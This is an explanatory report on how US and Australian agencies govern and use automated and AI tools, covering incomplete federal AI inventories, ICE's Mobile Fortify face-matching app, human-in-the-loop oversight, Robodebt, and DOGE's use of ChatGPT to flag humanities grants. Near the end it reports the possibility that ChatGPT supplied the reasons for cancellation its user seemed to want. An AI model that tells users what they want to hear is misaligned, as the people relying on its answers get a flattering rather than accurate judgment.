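| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply | No updated inventory |

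NASA's spokesperson described the system differently from how it was listed in the agency's own inventory. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the Biden administration.

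Homeland Security published its update in late July, almost four months late, with most of the answers for its high-impact uses filled in. Vought's rule was to stop any tool that did not comply, so Anex-Ries asked what had been happening since April with the tools that previously had no information about safeguards. Vought gave OMB the right to ask for proof, but he gave no one outside an agency the power to switch off its systems.

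Das and colleagues found that agencies had left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9 percent) of the deployed high-impact entries. Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of these, so the figure mostly describes one department. FedScoop reports that the department has since filled in its compliance fields. It may have done much of the work before reporting it, so the blank answers are hard to interpret.

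Completed answers can also be uninformative. For many systems, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the person in charge had relied on the department's AI governance practices. These answers do not show what anyone tested or found.

### Waivers and pilots

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review, although the tool did not need a waiver because the department had rated it not high-impact.

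The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies comply with the minimum practices, because they have easier ways to avoid them. An official can reclassify the system, or the agency can call it a pilot. A pilot must be small, short and certified, and the agency must let people opt in or out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable.

These conditions suit a real trial. An agency can't learn how a tool performs in an office without trying it there, and requiring the full paperwork for a two-week test with ten volunteers would discourage useful experiments. But Vought set no limit on how many people a trial could include or how long it could last.

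Homeland Security had reported that an ICE tool that captures and analyzes license plates became operational in September 2025. FedScoop reported that in the July 2026 inventory, ICE moved the tool back to "pilot" without giving a reason and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". ICE may have scaled the tool back to a small trial. If it only changed the label, drivers face the same surveillance and ICE has fewer duties. Drivers also can't realistically opt out of having their plates read.

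In the same inventory, ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then reported in July 2026 that it had been in use since June 2025. Because of the earlier entry, ICE did not have to answer the inventory's questions about safeguards for the tool.

### Mobile Fortify

ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people, on 20 May 2025. An agent captures someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's systems compare them with government records and return possible matches, along with biographic information.

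In its January 2026 inventory, DHS listed the app as deployed and high-impact. It also listed the following as "in progress": testing before deployment, the impact assessment, the independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, an appeal process and user feedback. By then ICE had been using the app for eight months, so it could no longer finish the testing before deployment.

Vought's one-year deadline probably explains why ICE thought it could continue. An agency that launched a system before April 2026 could read the deadline as permission to do the impact assessment later, although Vought required one before deployment.

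The app had an authorization to operate, but the systems listed beside that authorization in the inventory are TVSI and ATS-C, not Mobile Fortify. This mismatch is an example of the problem that Das and colleagues describe. Members of Congress had asked whether anyone tested the app before its launch. As MeriTalk noted, the department states in its inventory entry that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app. CBP owns and operates the models, and the department refers readers to CBP for details.

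Even careful testing of face-matching software by CBP might not cover the way ICE uses it. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. At an airport gate, it might compare a traveler with the 300 people booked on a flight, and the chance of a false match would be about 0.03 percent. If an ICE agent on the street scans someone who is not in a database of one million faces, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, assuming independent comparisons). A stricter matching threshold would lower that figure but miss more true matches. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why ICE needed a test of its own use.

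According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, ICE also relied on a privacy threshold analysis for the app, although Homeland Security's policy calls for a full privacy impact assessment of apps that collect biometric data. Agencies normally use the shorter threshold analysis to decide whether they need a full assessment. In its analysis, ICE acknowledged that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

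Federal agents used the app during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026 (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*). The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but it is unclear how many involved a face scan. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police already had access to such an app (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

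It is unclear whether Mobile Fortify now has a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. FedScoop reported that high-impact entries in the July inventory were generally complete, but did not report whether this app had those safeguards. If the app lacked them after 3 April, and had no waiver, ICE should have stopped using it. The plan to share face scanning with local police suggests that ICE was still committed to the technology in June.

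### Why failing projects continue

An agency may also keep a system that does not work. The best direct evidence is *AI innovation at the boundaries* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026), which followed a generative AI project in a Finnish public organization for nearly a year and a half. The tool was meant to help claims specialists make decisions. It repeatedly fell short of its main promises, but the team kept developing it.

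Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine recurring justifications for continuing the project. Three were especially persuasive together: the tool would make decisions faster and more consistent, reduce the mental load on staff, and make the treatment of citizens fairer. A manager who cared little about saving money could still support the project for the sake of staff or claimants.

The explanation for the failures also changed. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (2026) summarizes how attention moved from the tool's outputs to the people and offices around it. Perhaps staff needed better training or prompts, or the documents were in the wrong format. Any of these could have been true, but nobody could say exactly why the tool failed, so it was hard to agree on what result would justify stopping.

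The team also expected newer language models to solve the problem, and was wrong several times. The expectation had some basis, since models have improved quickly, but an agency can use it to excuse almost any failure because a better model is always on the way. To avoid this, an agency would have to decide before a trial which result would end it, and by what date.

This study covers one project, so it cannot show how often governments keep failing tools. Some American agencies do retire theirs. In July 2026 ICE reported that it had retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to evade the authorities. ICE did not publicly explain the decision, so other agencies can't learn much from it.

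### What waiting costs the public

Delay harms people too, although they may never know that a better service was available. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a growing gap in agencies' adoption of AI, MeriTalk reported. In the inventories, agencies often cite staff shortages as a reason for using AI, and some expect faster processing to get people their benefits sooner. Stopping a system can also do harm. The Coast Guard has retired a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and rescues could become harder if nothing equally good replaced it.

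Suppose an AI tool would shorten the wait for benefits by ten days for each of 5,000 claimants a month. With two more months of testing, claimants would wait a total of 100,000 days longer. Suppose also that the tool has a one-in-four chance of a hidden fault, which the tests would find. The fault would wrongly deny 100 people a month, and each would need 300 days to win an appeal. If the agency skipped the tests and took a year to notice the fault, the expected delay from wrongful denials would be 0.25 × 100 × 12 × 300, or 90,000 days, so launching early would be slightly better.

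The answer depends on how long the agency takes to notice the fault. If good monitoring revealed it in three months, the expected loss from launching early would fall to 22,500 days. If nobody noticed for two years, the loss would rise to 180,000 days, and the agency should test first. The calculation also weights all days equally, although a day without any benefits after a wrong denial is probably worse than a day of ordinary waiting. If each day after a wrong denial counted double, the agency should test first even if it took only a year to notice the fault.

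An agency can also make the tests faster. If more testers could do the same work in one month, 50,000 days would be lost to the delay instead of 100,000, and the agency could keep every check. War on the Rocks makes the related point that, for the Pentagon, building up the workforce, policy and infrastructure to spread AI widely is harder than getting the newest model first.

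## What front-line staff do with the AI they are given

After an agency approves a tool, caseworkers, police officers and judges still decide how much to rely on it. Even if a mandate requires a caseworker to open a risk score, she may skim it or follow it when it is wrong.

### How routines become policy

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how front-line staff work. Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly, and that their goals are vague or in conflict. A welfare office, for instance, has to be generous to people in need and strict about fraud. Hiring more staff helps only a little, because a better service attracts more users. Workers therefore invent routines to cope. They make people wait, sort them into rough types, favor cases that are likely to go well and lower their own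 idea of what the job requires.

Lipsky argued that the routines front-line staff use to manage their workload, added up over thousands of cases, effectively become the policy. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 claims a week and has time to read 40 of them carefully. She starts sending back any claim with a missing document without reading the rest of it. Her rule, which no legislator voted for, then affects a claimant who forgot a payslip more than the statute does.

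A tool that summarizes claims would give her another way to cope. Her managers may have approved the summaries to help her read the files, but with 60 claims on her desk she may read only the summaries. Lipsky's theory implies that her workload will shape how she uses the tool more than the instructions for it will.

Lipsky considered discretion essential wherever rules are ambiguous, complex or contradictory, as Goldsmith and Yang (2026) explain in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Rigid rules make officials more predictable, but they also force officials to act even when the result is plainly harmful.

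### Who gains discretion when software arrives

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were taking this discretion away from caseworkers. In the first step they described, officials work through fields on a screen, and in the second, software decides routine cases by itself. The designers who turn a law into code then have the real discretion. A designer who has to define "income" for a grants program settles thousands of cases at once, without meeting the applicants.

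*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) retells Virginia Eubanks's account of an American case from the same decade. When Indiana modernized applications for food aid and Medicaid, it replaced interviews by career caseworkers with online forms and a call center, whose new employees lacked the experience to deal with complex cases. Denials rose by 50 percent. Without the interviews, the agency had probably lost a chance to notice and fix mistakes in an application before they led to a denial.

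Later research supports part of the Dutch argument. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that data specialists in the Netherlands Police exercise their own discretion, which researchers had known little about. But front-line discretion has not disappeared. In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, Goldsmith and Yang (2024) called the fear that it would disappear "understandable but imprecise". They expect AI to spread discretion over several levels. Software would take over routine tasks, caseworkers would concentrate on cases that need judgment, and supervisors would get data on whether officials treat similar people alike.

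Their argument is mainly conceptual, and it depends on what managers do with the time saved. If an agency cuts staff hours by as much as the software saves, its caseworkers will be as rushed as before. Supervisors may also know less about how caseworkers make decisions than they think. Goldsmith and Yang cite Jorna and Wagenaar's 2007 study of Dutch subsidies, which found that monitoring software recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion they used. A manager with such data could see that a caseworker approved 200 recommendations, but not whether she thought about any of them.

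Staff who receive a mandated tool can defer to it, use it selectively or avoid it. Most of the experiments and field studies on these responses date from before 2025 and deal with scores and predictions, not chatbots. They are outdated as evidence about the technology, but staff habits have probably changed less.

### Deference

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for other evidence. Psychologists have documented it in aviation and health care, where people work with reliable systems for years.

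In London police trials of live face recognition, software compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged whether each match looked right before acting on it. Green (2021) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were, so at least two-thirds of the matches they accepted were wrong. The officers rejected some matches, but their review removed far fewer errors than a policy-maker might assume.

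Deferring to an AI tool can also be a reasonable habit. Suppose the tool flags 200 claims and is wrong about four. A reviewer who approves every flag will be right 98 percent of the time, and she will have little reason to change because she may never hear from the people harmed by the four errors. An agency that counts only correct decisions would consider her excellent. To learn whether her review is useful, it would have to count how many of the four errors she catches.

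### Selective use

Experiments with Dutch participants suggest that people don't usually defer blindly to a tool, at least when they first encounter it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked people to assess teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants gave the algorithm's advice no more weight than the expert's.

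The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. When the teacher predicted to perform poorly came from a negatively stereotyped minority, 12.3 percent of participants followed the prediction, compared with 8.6 percent otherwise. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine again made no significant difference. Most participants rejected the prediction in both conditions, but their willingness to follow it depended partly on the teacher's background, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

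The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Officials may be fairer than the general public in this respect. However, the experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to this mistake.

Police officers were selective in another way. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. To help seal off the area, the officer chose between two locations, one of which a mock AI system recommended. The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to find out which location would feel right. In the robbery, for example, it was the one near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in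 fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the intuitive location and whether it gave a reason.

Across 294 completed scenarios, officers' trust in advice was 0.38 points higher on a seven-point scale when the advice matched their professional judgment. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the advice, although the margin of error ranged from almost no effect to a large one. Adding an explanation had no significant effect on trust.

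Selten and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think. Average trust in unexplained advice was 4.73 when it went against the officers' intuition and 5.26 when it agreed, both above the middle of the scale. The researchers also did not score the choices as right or wrong, so the officers' skepticism may have been good judgment or stubbornness. The officers were new to the system, and they might defer to it much more after a year with a tool that was nearly always right.

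An officer who follows a tool only when he already agrees with it makes the same decisions he would make without it. The tool corrects none of his mistakes, but it may make him more confident in them and leave a record suggesting that an independent system supported him. An agency that bought the tool to reduce bias would get no benefit, even if the tool were perfectly fair.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but recent results are discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested textual, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and lay people. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not lead to better decisions. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, describe the goal as "appropriate"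 reliance, neither stubbornly rejecting AI advice nor complacently accepting it. An explanation that raises trust without improving decisions pushes people toward complacency.

### Avoidance

Kentucky is the best-documented case of officials moving away from a mandated tool. Judges there decide whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the state had used some kind of algorithm for this since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, explicitly to reduce incarceration. Judges had to consider the risk assessment but did not have to follow it.

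The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

An evaluation in the reform's first year would have reported a success more than twice as large as the one that lasted. Current American mandates risk the same mistake, because leaders ask for monthly usage figures and for demonstrations within six months. Early counts can show whether staff have tried a tool, but not whether they will keep using it once attention moves elsewhere.

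The economist Alex Albright studied a different part of the same reform. Between 2011 and 2013, the predictions that Kentucky judges received stayed the same while the recommendations attached to them changed. This let Albright separate the effects of the two, and the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. Whoever decides that a certain score should carry the words "release without bail" is therefore making policy, even if a statistician produced the score. The result is consistent with Stevenson's, because judges can respond to a recommendation when it is new and still return to old habits over several years.

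Virginia adopted risk assessment statewide in 2002, and Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that many judges in both states ignored the recommendations. Whether that was a failure depends on their reasons. A judge may have information that the score lacks, such as that the defendant has just found a job and a place to live, but a judge who ignores every score because he has always demanded bail is continuing the old policy.

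Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight American jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer risk assessments can also override them. A judge may therefore receive a recommendation that an officer has already changed, and an auditor who compares only scores and rulings could attribute the officer's decision to the judge.

### Chatbots, with and without permission

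Newer evidence on generative AI shows more about how widely officials use it than about what they do with its answers. In 2025, 86.7 percent of US agencies reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports, up from 39.0 percent a year earlier. Das and colleagues caution that part of the increase probably comes from a new form that let an agency answer once for all its staff. Gray Barrett, who leads work on AI training for State Department staff, estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). That would be 5 percent of a 40-hour week.

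It is less clear how much of that time staff then spend checking the output. Shorey cites a survey, not limited to government, in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2025 study by Law and Varanasi, which found that workers in various sectors had taken on responsibility for verifying or overriding generative AI output. For a caseworker, checking output is a new task on top of a full caseload, and Lipsky would expect her to find a shortcut.

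Some staff use AI without permission, and reliable counts are scarce, partly because people rarely report their own rule-breaking. Shorey compares two surveys. In October 2023, mayors' answers suggested that only 2 percent of cities were using AI. In September 2024, more than half of senior federal, state and local government workers said they used AI applications regularly. She suggests that part of the gap may reflect the difference between uses an agency has approved for a purpose and uses individuals have worked into their day. The surveys were almost a year apart and covered different people and different questions, so we can't tell from them how large that part is.

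Unapproved use bypasses most of the safeguards in the earlier stages of the chain. If a caseworker pastes a medical file into a personal chatbot account to get a summary, the agency has no test results for that task and no record of the summary, and it may have lost control of the data. A claimant who appeals will find the caseworker's decision in the file but not the summary behind it. Banning this would not reduce caseloads, so some staff would probably continue more discreetly.

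Chatbots could also make selective use easier. An officer who disagrees with a risk tool's single score must at least override it. A caseworker who dislikes a chatbot's assessment can rephrase the question until she gets one she likes, then record only the last answer. If the Dutch police results also apply to chatbots, many officials would stop asking as soon as the answer matched their first impression.

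### Whether a person can check the machine

Most policies address these risks by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the system's output before it takes effect. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this requirement as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. Some agencies also treat human review as a reason to exempt a system from the high-impact rules.

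Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, as the London police trials suggest. Second, agencies feel able to adopt faulty or controversial tools they would otherwise hesitate to use, because they expect a person to catch the errors. If the person can't, the oversight rule has made the public less safe, since the agency might not have adopted the tool without it. The rule also lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability by blaming the operator.

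Reviewers fail partly because they lack time. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). A reviewer who receives 200 flagged cases in an eight-hour day, for example, would have 2.4 minutes for each if she took no breaks. In that time she would have to open the file, read the evidence, compare it with the flag, make a decision and record it.

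If a proper review takes 12 minutes, she can do 40 a day, and the agency needs five reviewers instead of one. If it has only one, she might give 20 cases the full 12 minutes, which leaves 80 seconds for each of the other 180. Her method of picking the 20 is a routine of the kind Lipsky described, and it may determine who gets a fair hearing. The same problem can arise with software that isn't AI. The EU's data protection supervisor also warns of flawed assumptions about human oversight, including oversight of systems that only apply fixed rules (EDPS, 2025).

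Reviewers may also lack training. US agencies had to report whether the operators of each deployed high-impact system received sufficient and periodic training, and they reported that such training was established for only 18.1 percent of these systems. Das and colleagues found that most of the positive answers came from Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Justice Department described training as in progress for all of its systems, and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. Excluding Veterans Affairs, which has since filled in its answers on safeguards, would raise the share to roughly three in ten. The agencies with training in place did not say what they taught operators about interpreting or overriding outputs.

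One reply to Green comes from evidence he discusses himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect used a risk tool that sometimes displayed wrong scores because of a technical fault. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The screeners also knew about the family and the call, whereas a London officer looking at two faces had little other information. People can catch a machine's errors under the right conditions, so an agency should find out whether its reviewers work under those conditions.

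Giving advice selectively may also help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment with a system that gave advice only when its advice seemed likely to improve on the person's own first prediction. People who received this selective advice made more accurate predictions than people who always received advice. The second group responded weakly to the advice and often failed to recognize when it would have helped. But the experiment also found an "imitation effect", in which people who repeatedly saw the algorithm's assessments began to copy its weaknesses in their own judgments. A reviewer who has worked with a tool for a year may therefore have picked up the same weaknesses, which would make them a poor check on it.

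Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool. He does not want to let the algorithm decide alone. Many agencies lack the time and skills this would take. Agencies with the same task and the same tool could reduce the work by sharing one study, but its findings may not apply to all of them, because a reviewer with 40 cases a day may perform very differently from one with 200.

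Staff cuts are leading some officials to question whether humans can stay in the loop. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants AI agents to do the work and report back. Will reported that Rojas would allow this only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop at the same event.

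Rojas works in IT security, and his conditions suit that field. Limited privileges can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they would not stop it from misjudging a farmer's loan application it has permission to assess. Vought's memorandum still requires human oversight of high-impact systems, regardless of an agency's staffing. Rojas and Green both doubt that the usual human reviewer can provide effective oversight, but Green would not deploy the tool until somebody has shown that the oversight works.

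For most federal systems, outsiders would have trouble telling whether an agency had taken Rojas's advice. In 2024 OMB asked agencies whether each AI system could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60 percent of the answers were no. OMB dropped the question in 2025.

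## Two cases traced from the order to the decisions

Agencies seldom publish the drafts and emails in which officials work out what an order means, so outsiders can rarely trace an order to the decisions that followed. Two cases are exceptions. In the first, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated an Australian program that wrongly claimed money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In the second, a lawsuit revealed how two officials used ChatGPT in 2025 to help cancel more than 1,400 American humanities grants.

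Robodebt used simple automation rather than machine learning. Its software compared two sets of records, divided one number by another and generated letters. The case is still relevant to AI because officials had to choose a method that their political leaders had not specified, and software then applied it to far more cases than staff could check. The arithmetic is also simple enough for anyone to see the mistake, whereas mistakes in an AI model are seldom that easy to see.

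### Robodebt: what counts as an overpayment

In late 2014 Australia's government was looking for ways to spend less on welfare. Scott Morrison became minister for social services that December and soon said the country needed a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law, while the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and recovered overpayments through its agency Centrelink.

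Officials in Human Services already had a proposal for software that would turn mismatches in income records into debts. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and employers reported each worker's pay for the year to the tax office. When officials compared the two, they found far more mismatches than staff had time to investigate. They expected the proposal to save the government more than A$1 billion over several years.

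But a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, and the tax office did not have those figures. Officials used an average instead, dividing the year's pay evenly across the fortnights and treating the result as the person's actual earnings.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She lawfully draws benefits for the next 13 fortnights, earns nothing and reports everything correctly. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Her pay for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight.

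| Per fortnight | First 13 (working) | Last 13 (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$560 |
| Benefit the law allows | None | A$560 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | None | A$360 |
| False overpayment | None | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment adds up to A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

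Suppose a second woman earns A$500 in all 26 fortnights, draws benefits for the last 13 and hides her pay. She does owe A$2,600. The tax office has the same A$13,000 on record for both women, so only payslips or bank statements can show which of them owes money. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but people often claim benefits because their work has stopped or become irregular.

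### What became of the legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. In February 2015 Morrison received a briefing which mentioned that the plan would require a change in the law, and he told officials to develop the plan. A few weeks later, a Cabinet committee approved a version that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed.

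According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that he was the general manager of business integrity at Human Services from 2008 to 2017.

Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, also blamed Morrison for taking the proposal to Cabinet without asking why it no longer needed new legislation, a finding he rejected. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption investigators later cleared him of corruption and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to the departments' shortcomings. Both conclusions could be right, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious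 question without being corrupt.

The government had another chance to reconsider in August 2018, when an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalized. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached the same conclusion, and the government finally acted, nearly five years after its own lawyers gave the first warning.

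### Fewer checks and more letters

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer looked into each mismatch that the department pursued, and could require an employer to hand over pay records. Staff had sometimes used averages when they had nothing better. Under the new system, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, usually online. If the person did not reply or could no longer find payslips from several years earlier, the software used the average. By late 2016, Human Services was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases its staff had previously investigated in a year.

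The department had therefore moved checking from trained officers to the people it suspected. Someone who had changed address might never see the letter, and the department could then use the average because they had not replied. Felicity de Somerville, a mother from Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

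In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services to say that the method was producing false debts, but the department kept using it. That March Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling was little use to anyone except the person whose debt Carney had reviewed. An appeal could have led to a public ruling against the department.

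The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in the same year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. Wilson was then a deputy secretary of Social Services, the department whose lawyers had given the original warning. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticized the letters and the online system but did not call averaging unlawful, and ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme.

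### The end of Robodebt and the findings on individuals

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a recipient who had sued, was invalid. The scheme ended in 2020. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That statement came from a government whose opponents had run the scheme, but the court's figure is also high.

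The government refunded the money and added A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Refunds do not cover everything people lost. ACOSS (2026), the national body for welfare charities, described people who had sold possessions or borrowed money to pay debts they did not owe, and others who had lost loved ones.

Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). She also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its illegality (The Daily Aus, *Crude and cruel*, 2023). She made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed section of her report, referred Morrison and five public servants to the anti-corruption commission.

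What followed was slow:

- The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. It said that the inquiry had already explored the conduct fully and that it could not impose sanctions itself, Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, reported.
- In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.
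- The anti-corruption commission reversed its decision and began an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four people.

It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. The investigators had obtained important admissions, but prosecutors could not use them in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

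Human Services defined "overpayment" in practice when it wrote a proposal that replaced fortnightly earnings with an average. The best chance to stop the proposal came a few months later, before Cabinet approved the scheme. Social Services had the legal advice and could have refused to support the submission, and Morrison could have asked why the proposal no longer called for new legislation. After the launch, the head of either department could have suspended averaging while getting a firm legal opinion, but a compliance officer like Taylor could only report what she saw.

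### The humanities grants: what counts as DEI

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds research, museums, archives and documentaries. Under the process Congress set up, outside experts review a grant proposal, a council makes a recommendation and the chair decides. The agency had rarely canceled a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could remember only a couple of cases in about two decades, and in those the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

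On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) programs and grants as far as the law allowed. He did not define DEI. A second order that day targeted and defined "gender ideology". In February he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House office for cutting spending.

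The fullest account of what happened next is a ruling by a federal judge in New York, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). The endowment's own staff first reviewed grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" for promoting DEI or the other subjects in the orders. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, later testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination. The ratings were therefore an early interpretation of the president's order, though one made by people who knew the grants.

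On 12 March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He accepted that these labels were subjective. He also said he discarded the list before the final selection, but he emailed himself a copy on the day he finished sending the termination notices, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

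### The prompt

Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 short descriptions to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and included an explanation. In a last sentence, which appears in the plaintiffs' memorandum but not in the ruling, he told ChatGPT to avoid two stock phrases.

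Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT either, and he testified that he did not know how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The test became broader at each stage. In his January order, Trump asked agencies to list recipients of money to "provide or advance" DEI programs. The endowment's staff rated grants for "promoting" DEI. Fox asked whether a grant related to DEI "at all". A history of slavery relates to diversity in some sense, but it may not promote any program or policy.

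The format probably made ChatGPT's answers worse. A chatbot writes its answer one piece at a time, so unless it reasons beforehand, it writes yes or no before any explanation. The explanation may then only justify that answer. The 120-character limit also left room for only about 20 words. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is plausible, since chatbots often tell users what they seem to want to hear, but the ruling describes no test of it. Fox could have asked a few of the endowment's specialists to label 50 grants and compared their answers with ChatGPT's.

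Some results were absurd. ChatGPT returned "yes" for a scholarly edition of Roman laws and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that the restoration celebrated the period's architecture and culture. Fortune (2026) reported on another canceled grant, $350,000 for a heating and cooling system.

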